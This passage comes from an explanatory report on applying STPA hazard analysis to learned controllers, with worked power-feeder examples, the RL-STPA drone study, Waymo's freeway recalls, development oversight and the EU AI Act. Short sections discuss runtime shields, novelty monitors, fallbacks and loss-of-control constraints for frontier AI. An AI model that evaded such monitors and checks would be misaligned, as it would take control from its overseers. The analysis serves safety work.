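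The feeder passes this check because its two rules apply in different contexts. The controller must inject when the voltage is below 0.95, and it must not inject more than 0.1 when the voltage is 1.04. With a stale reading, however, the controller cannot determine which context it is in, and no order is safe in both. Thomas's report states the general principle that a controller cannot be designed to act safely if it cannot determine the conditions on which safety depends. The engineers therefore have to improve the feedback or provide a fallback. In the example, each inverter can also measure the voltage at its own terminals and adjust its reactive power by a fixed rule, without outside orders.

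The tables can grow very large, but engineers can fill them faster by writing general rules and having software apply each one to every matching row. A rule might say, for example, that injecting above 1.05 is always hazardous. The software can also report rows that no rule covers and rows where two rules conflict. According to the *Primer*, analysts have filled tables of hundreds of rows this way with only a few rules.

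The procedure revealed missing entries every time its authors applied it to tables they had earlier made by hand. But engineers can still misjudge a row, and the procedure is complete only for the conditions somebody has listed. The feeder's table, for instance, has no variable for other equipment that might be changing the voltage at the same time.

### Step 4: loss scenarios

In the last step, the analyst explains how the hazards could occur. Leveson and Thomas start from an unsafe control action and work backwards to its possible causes. The controller may have failed, its rule for choosing commands may be flawed, another controller may have given it a bad command, or its process model may be wrong. If the process model is wrong because of bad feedback, the analyst also has to explain why the feedback was bad. A second group of scenarios covers safe commands that do not take effect.

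According to Leveson and Thomas, the most common mistake is to list single causes, such as "wheel speed sensor failure", instead of showing how several causes combine in a scenario. Berger finds the official account of this step rather vague and supplies questions to ask about each part of the system, such as how a controller's model of its state could become wrong. But many entries in Berger's own example, an autonomous machine that carries goods around an industrial site, are still single causes, such as a sensor failure. The example also assumes that the machine's basic driving functions work correctly, so it does not test how well the step handles a learned component in those functions.

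Thomas has since tried to make this step as orderly as the third. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025), the analyst writes broad scenarios in four classes, looks for solutions, and only then adds detail. The first two classes explain why a controller would give an unsafe command, and the other two explain how a hazard could arise even though the command was safe.

In the first class, controller behaviour, the controller receives correct information and still acts unsafely. Thomas's example is the Mars Polar Lander, whose software shut down the engines because of a touchdown signal it had stored earlier. In the template for this class, the scenario is roughly that the software stops the engines in the air while the touchdown input correctly shows that the lander is in the air. This makes it easy to see that the software lacked a rule against stopping the engines without a current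 sign of landing. Thomas already knew the probable cause of the loss, so the example shows that the template can express the flaw but doesn't show that analysts would have found it in time.

On the feeder, suppose that a crew has switched part of the line to a longer route and X has doubled to 0.20. The controller receives the new switch positions and a fresh, correct reading of 0.94. Its training data never included this arrangement, and it still behaves as if X were 0.10. It orders an injection of 0.6, which should raise the voltage by 0.06 to 1.00. The voltage rises by 0.12 and reaches 1.06. This gives a second unsafe control action:

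- UCA-2: The feeder controller orders an injection large enough to take the voltage past 1.05 when customer voltage is below 0.95, the latest reading is fresh and the wiring has changed [H-1]

To explain why a controller would do such a thing, an analyst can ask people who know the system. Thomas reports that this took under 15 minutes on one real project. More rigorously, the analyst can go through a general model of a controller and consider its responsibilities, its rules for choosing commands, its process model, how it interprets its inputs, its operating mode, and any other inputs that might override the correct one. In *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, Thomas (2024) applies the four types of unsafe control action to the process model: the controller may never update the model, update it incorrectly, update it too late, or stop updating it too soon. All of this is harder when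 the controller's rules are implicit in learned weights, where nobody can read them.

**Feedback.** In the second class, the information is wrong, late or missing. The injection at 1.04 is an example, and it occurred although nothing in the feeder, the inverters or the controller had broken. The meters measured 0.97 while a cloud covered the district. When the cloud moved on, the solar panels delivered 0.7 more real power. If R is also 0.10, the first term of the approximation gives a rise of 0.10 × 0.7 = 0.07, which takes the voltage to 1.04. Meanwhile, the communications link had stalled, and the device that collects the readings kept sending the last one. Because the reading had no timestamp, the controller treated it as new.

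**Path of the command.** In the third class, the controller gives a safe command that is lost or altered before it acts on the process. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a wiring error that keeps a braking command from reaching the brakes. On the feeder, suppose the voltage is 1.06 and the controller correctly orders the inverters to absorb 0.3, which should lower the voltage to 1.03. If the order is lost, or the inverters receive it but are already working at full capacity, the voltage stays at 1.06. The situation gets worse if the controller assumes that its earlier orders succeeded, which Leveson and Thomas describe as a common flaw where no feedback confirms the result.

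**Process behaviour.** In the fourth class, the equipment carries out the command it receives, but the process does not respond as it should. An aircraft's brakes may grip the wheels while the tyres slide on a wet runway. On the feeder, the inverters absorb 0.3 as ordered, but at the same moment a separate controller at the substation changes a transformer's tap setting because voltage is low on a neighbouring feeder. The change raises the voltage on this feeder by 0.03 and cancels the effect of the inverters, so customers still receive 1.06. The analyst could not have found this conflict from the context table, which had no variable for the transformer, but can now add one.

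Thomas, who devised the four-class approach, lists its uses since 2016 in the nuclear, space, aviation, car and software industries, and reports that they always turned up scenarios that earlier work had missed. He also acknowledges that the approach has more rules and takes longer to teach, and that it is unclear whether the analysis itself takes longer.

### From scenarios to constraints

Each scenario should lead to at least one constraint, and each constraint should carry a reference to the scenario behind it. For the feeder they could read:

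| Constraint | Scenario | Traces to |
|---|---|---|
| C-2: When the switches are in an arrangement that engineers have not tested with the controller, the controller must stop giving orders and the inverters must follow their local rule. | Controller behaviour | UCA-2, H-1 |
| C-3: Every reading must carry its time of measurement. If the latest reading is older than a set limit, the controller must stop giving orders and the inverters must follow their local rule. | Feedback | UCA-1, H-1 |
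| C-4: Each inverter must report its reactive power output, and the control room must receive an alarm if an order has not taken effect within a set time. | Path of the command | H-1 |
| C-5: The substation's controller must not raise the voltage while customer voltage on this feeder is above 1.05. | Process behaviour | H-1 |

The last two constraints trace directly to the hazard because the feeder controller did nothing unsafe in those scenarios. H-1 leads to injury, damaged equipment and loss of supply. If someone later proposes to drop the time from each reading to save bandwidth, an engineer can follow the references from C-3 to the stale reading, the excessive injection, the high voltage and the burnt-out appliance. The references also help an organisation rank its constraints by the losses they prevent. Berger writes most of the constraints only at this point, and skips the earlier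 ones for individual controllers because they take effort and the fourth step does not need them.

Several of the constraints refer to "a set limit" or "a set time" without giving a value. Leveson and Thomas also leave values unspecified in their braking example. The analysis shows that a reading can be too old to use, but the utility has to study how fast passing clouds change the voltage before it can set a maximum age.

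The *Primer* allows an analyst to stop tracing causes as soon as engineers have an effective remedy. For the feeder, engineers could add a limiter, a simple piece of conventional software that blocks any order it calculates would take the voltage past 1.05. They would not have to know why the learned controller had given the order, but the limiter would need its own fresh voltage reading and the correct value of X for the present wiring. If it used the same stale reading of 0.97, it would calculate a final voltage of 1.00 and let the injection through.

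## What changes when the controller has been learned?

It can be very hard to find out why a learned controller gave a dangerous order. Most of the difficulty arises in the fourth step of an STPA. Engineers may therefore have little choice but to rely on safeguards like the limiter.

### Inside the controller

The computer at the English reactor followed a written instruction to hold its controls when a fault occurred. Anyone who checked the program against the cooling constraint could have found the conflict. A neural network contains no such instruction. It computes commands from readings using a large set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with conventional control systems, which engineers divide into modules for perception, planning and motor control and can check one at a time. A network trained by reinforcement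 learning may go straight from observation to action, with no separate modules to test.

A learned controller's process model is in the same weights as its control algorithm. An analyst can see which data enter the network but not how the network uses them. The National Academies give the example of a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background. Engineers can look for such shortcuts by changing the backgrounds of test images, but they will find only shortcuts that involve something they thought to change.

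Reinforcement learning also puts a reward in place of the goal. Training searches for the behaviour that maximises the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. A safety constraint forbids something outright, but in a sum of rewards, a large enough gain elsewhere can make up for a violation. Discounting also shrinks distant penalties. With γ = 0.99, a penalty 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of the same penalty now. Some training methods include explicit constraints, but Senczyszyn and colleagues note that these methods only bound the probability of a violation, and that someone has to specify the constraints beforehand. An STPA is one way to obtain them.

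Models that learn from examples rather than rewards, like the ones that reproduce calculated voltage settings around Nagano, have a related weakness. Training usually minimises the average error over the data set, so a model can score well while making larger errors in rare conditions. Engineers can give more weight to errors in dangerous conditions during training, if they know which conditions those are.

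Behaviour can also change when conditions differ from the training data. The National Academies describe three ways this happens. The data may not cover everything the system was meant to handle, as with the feeder's rerouted wiring. The data may come from a simulator that differs from the real process, a risk for any controller trained as the Fadhili agents were. Or rare cases may become common, as when a hospital with very different patients adopts a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital. No part breaks in any of these cases, and the controller may keep issuing commands that look normal.

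A learned component can also sit in the feedback path, such as a camera system that reports what is on the road. Engineers can usually treat a working thermometer as correct to within a known tolerance, but a learned classifier will sometimes be completely wrong even when its camera works perfectly. The National Academies conclude that designers must plan for such errors because these systems will never be perfect.

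### What the analyst can still do

The analyst can still list unsafe control actions, because whether a command is hazardous depends on the process and its surroundings. Injecting reactive power when the voltage is already too high is hazardous whether the command came from a person, a fixed rule or a neural network.

Baumgart and Punnekkat, in *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, show that an analyst can find unsafe control actions from outputs alone. They studied autonomous vehicles that carry rock around a quarry, and describe no learned component. They used only the messages that pass between a remote operator, the fleet's control system and one vehicle, and needed no knowledge of the software that steers the vehicle. In a first brainstorming session, they found 15 unsafe control actions. One was a message that releases the vehicle from fleet control without a request, which could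 leave it moving with no controller connected.

The context tables also carry over, but a variable that makes no difference to the hazard may still affect the network's behavior. Analysts merge rows that differ only in such a variable, so a table about bears and dogs would leave out snow. The merged row is still correct about the danger, but it doesn't show a tester that the controller may behave well in some of the contexts it covers and badly in others.

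### RL-STPA

RL-STPA, which Senczyszyn and colleagues published in April 2026 with funding from the United States Army, is an attempt to fill the gap in the fourth step with experiments. The first step, defining losses and hazards, is the same as in an ordinary STPA. In the second step, which changes most, the analyst divides the mission into subtasks, mainly by phases in time, instead of drawing a control structure. Other divisions can come from experts or from a search for states in which the network's internal activity looks similar. The analyst tests the agent on each subtask separately, but the agent still learns the whole mission at once, because splitting up the training might lose useful strategies that span several phases.

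The analyst next lists unsafe control actions for each subtask and looks for their causes by disturbing the simulation in three ways:

- **Sensors:** random noise, a delay of up to five frames, or a blockage of up to half the field of view.
- **Actuators:** random noise, or a lag of up to five time steps.
- **Surroundings:** wind up to 40 miles per hour, fog, and moving obstacles.

These groups correspond roughly to three of Thomas's four classes of scenario: bad feedback, a command that is lost or altered on its way, and a process that responds unexpectedly. Tests without disturbances can expose the fourth class, in which the controller has good information but still acts unsafely.

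Engineers use the results to limit where the agent may operate and to change its training. If landings go wrong in wind, for example, they can add windier training runs or penalise hard touchdowns. They then retrain the agent and repeat the analysis until the agent meets the safety criteria.

### The drone study

Senczyszyn and colleagues demonstrated the method on a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. They modelled it on the Crazyflie 2.0, a small quadcopter, and gave it a laser rangefinder, satellite positioning and motion sensors. It had to stay below 15 metres per second, keep at least 0.25 metres from obstacles, and deliver within half a metre of its target. The first of three hazards was violating the minimum separation.

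They trained the agent for 20 million time steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that restricts how much each update can change the agent's behaviour. They divided the mission into takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing, but report results only for obstacle avoidance. In that test the drone starts on one side of an obstacle and has to reach a target on the other. A special penalty scores how close it comes:

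Penalty = −5 × (0.25 − d) / 0.25

Here d is the measured distance to the obstacle in metres. A drone that passes at half the required separation scores −2.5, and one that touches the obstacle scores −5.

Success fell steeply as the wind rose:

| Wind (metres per second) | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

In still air, replacing the single tree with a cluster of three reduced success to 90% over 20 runs. Neither wind nor a faulty sensor can explain these failures, which Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute to avoidance that was too weak. In the 9-metre wind, the drone sometimes reacted too weakly and sometimes too strongly.

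They conclude that the agent is safe to deploy in conditions close to its training, with obstacles of constant size and wind up to 4.5 metres per second. Their results do not support this. Even in still air with one tree, where every run succeeded, the drone violated the minimum separation. They did not count this as a loss scenario because the drone hit nothing, but it is the first hazard on their list, and STPA is meant to prevent hazards whether or not a loss follows. At 4.5 metres per second, one run in twenty failed outright. Twenty runs are also very few. Even if all twenty succeed, the true failure rate could be almost 14% at 95% confidence.

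Senczyszyn and colleagues responded to the separation problem by adding a penalty for it to the training reward and training the agent for another 3 million steps at each wind level. They do not report how the retrained agent performed, so the study shows that the method can find weaknesses in a learned controller but not that it can remove them. They also do not report results for the sensor and actuator disturbances.

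### What experiments cannot replace

Perturbation tests show that failures accompany wind, but not what in the network produces them. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that their method is not guaranteed to find every scenario and depends on how faithful the simulator is. The unsafe control actions are vaguer than in an ordinary STPA, because the analysis treats "obstacle avoidance" as a single control action when it is a behaviour made up of many commands. Saying that the drone avoided a tree too weakly is close to saying that it came too near the tree.

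The number of tests required is another limit. The three groups of disturbances contain eight quantities, so testing five levels of each would require 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations. Running each combination 20 times would take about 7.8 million flights. Senczyszyn and colleagues therefore propose sampling the more important regions more heavily, which requires some idea of which regions are dangerous. The drone study tested one tree with wind and three trees without wind, but reports no test of three trees with wind.

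Replacing the control structure with subtasks also removes the people from the analysis. Somebody has to decide whether the weather is fit for a flight, and a control structure would show who decides and what information they have. An analyst could keep both the control structure and the subtasks by drawing the ordinary diagram with the learned controller as one box and using RL-STPA's experiments to study what happens inside it.

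RL-STPA is easy to confuse with STPA-RL, which Chang, Kwon and Kwon published in 2024. In STPA-RL, the analyst uses reinforcement learning to find loss scenarios within a traditional STPA, so the system under study need not have a learned component.

### Operating limits

If engineers cannot establish how a learned controller will behave in all conditions, they can restrict it to conditions in which they have tested it. This limit is a safety constraint, and some controller has to enforce it, using feedback that shows whether conditions are still within the limit. The simulated drone, for example, has a wind limit but no sensor that measures wind directly. A person on the ground would have to measure it, perhaps some distance from the trees, or the drone would have to infer it from its own movements.

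The National Academies recommend a detector that identifies when a system has left its operating domain, the range of conditions it was designed for. They also recommend a novelty detector for every learned component, to raise an alarm when an input is unlike anything in the training data. Both detectors may themselves be learned components and make errors. A network tends to represent only the features it needed for its training task, so it can miss an object that is new in some other respect. Engineers can test a detector on novel inputs held back from training, but they cannot check before deployment whether those resemble the novel inputs it will encounter in use.

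A sensitive detector also raises false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a controller is outside its limits in one reading out of 1,000, and that a detector catches 99% of these readings and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In 100,000 readings, it will catch 99 of the 100 departures and raise 999 false alarms, about ten for each departure it catches. If every alarm shuts down the learned controller, the operators will be tempted to make the detector less sensitive.

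The system can also act more cautiously as uncertainty grows. In the National Academies' example, a car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead slows down and moves closer until it can. This works only if the component's confidence estimates are accurate. If it gives a 99% probability that a pedestrian will go to one of a set of places, the pedestrian should go to one of them 99% of the time. Engineers calibrate these estimates on data that should resemble the conditions of use, so a change in conditions can make both the prediction and the confidence estimate wrong.

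### Runtime checks and fallback

A runtime check, such as the feeder's limiter, examines each command and overrides it if it looks dangerous. Researchers in reinforcement learning call such a check a shield. Senczyszyn and colleagues consider shields effective against known hazards but weak against behaviour the designers did not anticipate. But a check on the hazard itself does not depend on anticipating the behaviour. For example, a check that keeps a drone away from trees will work against any strange manoeuvre, provided it measures the distance correctly and acts early enough.

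A check that acts early enough to be dependable can require a much slower drone. At 15 metres per second, the drone covers its 0.25-metre margin in about 17 milliseconds, so a check that waited until then would be useless. The drone's stopping distance is v²/2a, where v is speed and a is deceleration. If it can brake at 10 metres per second squared, an illustrative figure, it needs 11.25 metres to stop, and the check has to intervene 11.5 metres from a tree. In a dense forest, it would intervene almost constantly. At 3 metres per second, the stopping distance is only 0.45 metres, and the check could wait until the drone was 0.7 metres away. A tailwind would lengthen both distances, so the check also needs a process model that includes wind.

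Fallback means handing control to something simpler, such as the inverters' local rule on the feeder or the existing control system beneath the agents at Fadhili. It can fail because its trigger never fires, as when a detector misses a novel condition. It can also do harm when the trigger fires correctly, as at the English reactor, where the computer froze the controls just after adding catalyst. A fallback therefore needs its own row in the context table for every state in which it might take over. A learned controller can make those states harder to handle. If it saves energy by running a plant closer to a limit, the conventional controller will take over with a smaller margin than its designers expected.

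### Waymo's freeway suspension

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, uses driving software that includes learned components. It twice withdrew its cars from freeways in 2026 after they drove into closed lanes. The first withdrawal followed incidents in April and May in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. In June the company recalled 3,871 cars. According to Just Auto, Waymo identified two causes in its filing, which could occur separately or together: the software gave too much priority to avoiding other dangers on the freeway, and it did not recognise the construction zone. Quartz (2026) reported that the remedy combined software changes with additional operating procedures.

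Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides from late July, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). The incidents then resumed too, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, a car in San Francisco tried to get round highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

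California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and the company then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). A second recall covered 4,488 cars. The interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways, and Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy in late November.

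Neither Waymo nor the regulators presented these events as an STPA, so a control-loop reading of them is an outside interpretation. The unsafe control action is the driving software's command to continue at speed when the lane ahead is closed. The two causes in the June filing belong to different parts of the loop. Failing to recognise a construction zone is a fault in the feedback or the process model. Giving too much priority to other hazards is a fault in how the controller chooses between commands, and better recognition would not fix it because it could occur even if the controller had recognised the zone.

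The same reading suggests why Waymo resorted to banning its cars from all freeways. A car can follow that ban by checking its position against a map. A narrower rule, such as staying out of closed lanes, depends on the car recognising a closure, which is one of the things that had gone wrong. The full ban is easier to enforce, but it also rules out the great majority of freeway trips, which have no closure on the route.

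Waymo issued another recall on the same day, after a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked the officer from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The software may have dropped the order to stop once it could no longer detect the officer. That would be the opposite of the flaw in the Mars Polar Lander's software, which kept a touchdown signal long after it had stopped being true.

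Waymo's overall record looks much better than these incidents suggest. The company says that over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that such totals are hard to interpret because the software and vehicles keep changing. The figures also end before the autumn incidents, though including those would hardly have changed them. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of the eleven closed-lane cases, so they would appear in a count of hazards but not in a count of crashes.

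## How does the analysis cover training, updates and regulation?

People at Waymo decided when to change the driving software and when to return the cars to freeways or withdraw them. A diagram of the loop that steers a car doesn't include those decisions, so an analyst adds a second loop, in which the learned model is the controlled process and the people who build it are the controllers.

### The development control structure

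This second loop belongs to what Leveson calls the control structure for development. A utility may retrain a learned controller every few months for as long as it is in service, so the development structure stays active long after the first release. For the invented feeder, it could look like this, from the top down:

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Sets duties for the utility, orders it to withdraw a model | Incident reports, technical documents |
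| Utility management | Sets budgets, deadlines and acceptance criteria | Test results, incident reports, staff concerns |
| Release manager | Releases a model, withdraws a model, orders retraining | Evaluation reports, monitoring data, planned changes to the line |
| Evaluation team | Accepts or rejects a trained model | Test results for each kind of weather and wiring |
| Training team | Sets the reward or error measure, starts and stops training | Scores on held-back data, reasons for rejections |
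| Data team | Chooses which readings to collect, keep and label | Gaps that other teams find in the data |

Monitoring connects the two structures. Someone has to compare the controller's orders with the voltages that follow and report the results to the release manager. RL-STPA, which feeds weaknesses found in simulation back into training, covers only the exchange between the evaluation and training teams.

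The loops run at different speeds. The feeder controller can correct a voltage within minutes, but correcting the controller may take months, because people have to notice the problem, collect data that cover it, retrain the model and test it. Until they finish, the feeder depends on its operating limits, its limiter and the inverters' local rule.

### Releasing and withdrawing a model

Suppose 98% of the utility's test data come from ordinary hours and 2% from hours when clouds move quickly across the district. The old model misses the target voltage by an average of 0.010 in both. A newly trained model misses it by 0.006 in ordinary hours and 0.060 under fast-moving cloud. Its overall average is 0.98 × 0.006 + 0.02 × 0.060 ≈ 0.007, so it looks about 30% better than the old one. But a miss of 0.060 from a target of 1.00 puts customers at 1.06 or 0.94, both out of range.

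- UCA-3: The release manager releases a new model when its orders under fast-moving cloud would take customer voltage out of range [H-1]

If the manager sees only the overall average, the loss scenario involves poor feedback. The remedy is to require the evaluation team to report results for each condition separately.

Going back to the old model after a bad release can be unsafe, because a crew may have made the longer route permanent in the meantime. The old model was trained on the shorter route, so it would order injections twice as large as the feeder needs.

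- UCA-4: The release manager withdraws the new model in favour of the previous one when the wiring has changed since the previous one's training [H-1]

Constraint C-2 prohibits the controller from issuing commands in an untested switch arrangement. It would prevent the harm only if someone checks the old model against the new wiring.

A manager may also withdraw a model too late. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) identifies wrong timing and wrong duration as potentially the hardest types of unsafe control action to overcome, because AI can act much faster than the people controlling it. If the feeder controller gives an order every minute and the manager takes an hour to decide, 60 more orders go out. The automatic fallback therefore has to act first, and the manager then decides whether to return the model to service.

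A new model's capabilities can also exceed what its safeguards can handle. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. One constraint is that safeguards must always match or exceed the deployed model's capabilities and autonomy. Another is that the system must detect any mismatch and then either upgrade the safeguards or restrict the model. Both constraints would suit the feeder. If a new version could also move transformer taps, a limiter that calculated only the effect of reactive power would miss some of its orders. Changes to a model's input files need the same care as new models, as the network company Cloudflare learned from an outage in 2025.

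### STPA for AI development

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) made an early attempt to apply STPA to the development of learned systems as well as their use. They applied Leveson and Thomas's handbook to three projects and turned their adaptations into PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), a guideline for people with no training in system safety.

PHASE keeps the four steps but changes how analysts begin. They look for losses in published catalogues of algorithmic harms, in regulations and among the people affected, so losses can include privacy or autonomy as well as death and injury. They then draw boundaries around parts of the process that somebody controls, such as collecting data, developing the model, or using it. Rismani and colleagues drew three boundaries for each project and produced nine control diagrams.

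The first project, in the Netherlands, used linear regression to estimate the risk of late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection, in premature babies before clinicians suspected it. A clinician decides how to respond to each alert. The second, in Canada, involved a reinforcement learning agent that sets insulin doses for people with diabetes without human involvement. The third covered text-to-image models, some of them based on transformers, that artists use for storyboards. All three projects had learned components, but none involved infrastructure.

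In the sepsis project, Rismani and colleagues found that the data team might choose input variables that already reflected a clinician's suspicion of sepsis. The model could then score well in tests, because its inputs would partly contain the answer, but be useless for early warning. For the image models, developers might set a safety filter's threshold badly because the analyst responsible for safety requirements had too little time before the launch. A recurring cause across the projects was that teams lacked feedback from each other. Model developers often used a data set that another group had collected, and they had no way to report problems to that group.

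To draw the diagrams, the analysts also had to decide who controlled whom. The sepsis alert is feedback if clinicians are free to ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the alert is a control action and the model partly controls the clinician. A utility whose operators are assisted by a model, as at Nagano, would have to make the same decision.

The hazards Rismani and colleagues listed are less convincing. One for the sepsis project is that the model misses its requirements for accuracy or similar measures. Under Leveson and Thomas's rules, this is a cause rather than a hazard, like "inverter failure" on the feeder, and a model could meet all those requirements and still contribute to a baby's death. Rismani and colleagues also sort unsafe control actions into malfunctions, poor design decisions or misuse, and poor communication. These are mostly reasons why unsafe actions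 occur, and such reasons belong in the fourth step. One of their examples, an insulin pump that cannot release the required dose, could be a case where a safe command is not carried out.

The study also did not compare PHASE with other methods, so it provides no evidence that PHASE finds more than they do. The lead author carried out all three analyses, and relied mainly on a preliminary meeting and a published paper to prepare for the sepsis analysis. The team then checked the findings against the literature and with experts, and four graduate students tried a draft of the guideline.

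Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that a diagram of control and feedback represents collaboration and social influence poorly, that the analyst's values affect the result, and that the analysis takes time and expertise. They also identify a limit specific to machine learning, which is that developers control the data and the model's architecture but not what the model learns. An analyst who draws the system boundary tightly around the model is therefore analysing a system that nobody fully controls.

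*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026), a later study that Dobbe worked on, extended the analysis to people outside the organisation. It examined software that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. The software applies written legal rules and has no learned component. Eight people from the city administration, ombudsmen's offices and civil society groups took part. Their contributions revealed hazards missing from the city's public register of algorithms, including deteriorating performance and the inability to contest a wrong decision. The researchers did not interview the software's developers, so the study is better evidence about oversight than about development.

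### A HAZOP for learned components

Process engineers use an older method, hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), which dates from the chemical industry of the 1970s. A team divides a plant into parts and combines guide words such as "no", "more" or "early" with properties such as flow. For "no flow", the team asks what could stop the flow and what would happen next.

Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, adapted HAZOP to systems with learned components and called the result HILLS. They applied it to the camera-based perception of an underwater robot that finds a dock and parks itself there. HILLS has three levels:

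- **The whole system.** "No action" leads to an erratic path, because the current pushes the robot about. One cause is missing camera data, and one remedy is a second guidance system that uses sound.
- **The model's life cycle.** "Wrong label" leads to poor predictions, because people made mistakes when labelling the training images. The remedies include checking the labels.
- **The inside of the network.** "Wrong extracting" means that layers of the network lose information from the image, for example because of unsuitable settings.

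Qi and colleagues gave some old guide words new meanings. "Less", which had meant too little water or additive, now means too little data. They also added words, including "perturbed" for data that an attacker has altered.

HILLS examines the network in more detail than STPA usually does, and its fixed guide words give a team specific questions about each stage of training. Qi and colleagues also consider HAZOP easier than STPA to carry out and explain. But HAZOP rests on the assumption that problems arise only when something deviates from the design intent. At the English reactor the computer did what its designers intended, and a network that perfectly maximises a badly chosen reward does not deviate either. STPA can find such cases because analysts ask whether a command is hazardous, whatever the designers intended. The robot example also has no separate part for monitoring, retraining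 or the decision to release a model, all of which are central to the development structure.

The links between the levels are the weakest part of HILLS. Qi and colleagues suggest looking for a causal connection where two levels share a guide word, such as "no" in "no action" and "no localisation". They concede that this works only if the experts happen to choose the same words. They also sketch a network of probabilities to connect causes across levels, but its numbers are only illustrative.

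Researchers disagree about how far into the model an analysis should go. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, object that attention has shifted from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", which they consider backwards. HILLS is compatible with their view, because it lets a team skip the inside of the network if the team has dealt with every hazard at the higher levels. On the feeder, a good limiter might make it unnecessary to study the weights, but the development structure would still need analysis because the release manager would have to decide whether each new model was fit for service.

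### The AI Act at the top of the structure

A regulator can require the organisations below it to do this work. The European Union's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission explains that the failure of such a system could endanger lives and health and seriously disrupt social and economic activity. It gives the example of a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre.

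For high-risk systems, Article 9 of the Act requires a risk management process that continues throughout the system's life. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It must also evaluate risks that emerge in use, and take measures against them. The Act does not prescribe a method, so a provider could use STPA to identify the risks. In STPA's terms, this legal duty is a control action by the regulator, and reports of serious incidents are part of the feedback.

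These duties do not yet apply to infrastructure. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. It cites the late arrival of technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. A provider that follows the official standards can presume compliance with the matching requirements. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only the quality management standard had appeared by then.

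The amendment also redefines "safety component" as a part intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure would endanger them. Systems that serve only non-safety purposes, such as optimising performance, do not count unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

The feeder controller is hard to classify under these rules. Its failure could start a fire, which suggests the duty would apply. But recital 55 of the original Act describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it without being necessary for it to function. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's commentary, *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, also describes the Commission's draft guidelines as setting narrow criteria for the high-risk class. The Act might therefore cover a learned limiter but not the learned controller it checks. The provider determines the intended purpose,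 so the regulator's process model depends partly on what the provider chooses to tell it.

Systems in service before 2 December 2027 are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendment does not specify whether retraining counts as a design change. Retraining can change the orders a network issues without changing its architecture, which is why the feeder's release manager has to treat every retrained model as a new release. If retraining does not count, a private utility's controller that enters service in November 2027 could be retrained for years without its provider becoming subject to Article 9.

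## What has STPA found in smart grids and distributed energy?

In the feeder example, one utility controller could command every inverter on the line. On a real feeder, control is usually more divided. Households own many of the solar panels, batteries, car chargers and thermostats, and the company that sends commands to these devices may not be responsible for the line's voltage.

Distributed energy resources are small generators, storage units and flexible loads. A company called an aggregator can combine thousands of them into a virtual power plant, which sells grid operators some of the services of an ordinary power station. *Virtual Power Plant Architecture and Resilient Design* (Culler, Stolworthy and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry estimate that virtual power plants in North America reached 37.5 gigawatts in 2025.

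### Aggregators in the control structure

Culler and colleagues describe four layers: customers and their devices at the bottom, then the aggregator, the distribution operator that runs the local lines, and the operator that balances the whole grid. The aggregator may send commands through each device manufacturer's software, or it may message households asking them to use less electricity. A household can ignore the message, and a thermostat on the home Wi-Fi can report back only while the Wi-Fi works. Commands can also skip a layer. In some regions the aggregator deals directly with the grid-wide operator, while in others the distribution utility reviews the aggregator's actions.

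Suppose customers on the feeder own batteries, and the grid-wide operator asks their aggregator for more power. Customer voltage is 1.03, and the aggregator orders the batteries to discharge 0.4. With R = 0.10, this raises the voltage by 0.10 × 0.4 = 0.04, to 1.07.

- UCA-5: The aggregator orders batteries on the feeder to discharge when the added power would take customer voltage past 1.05 [H-1]

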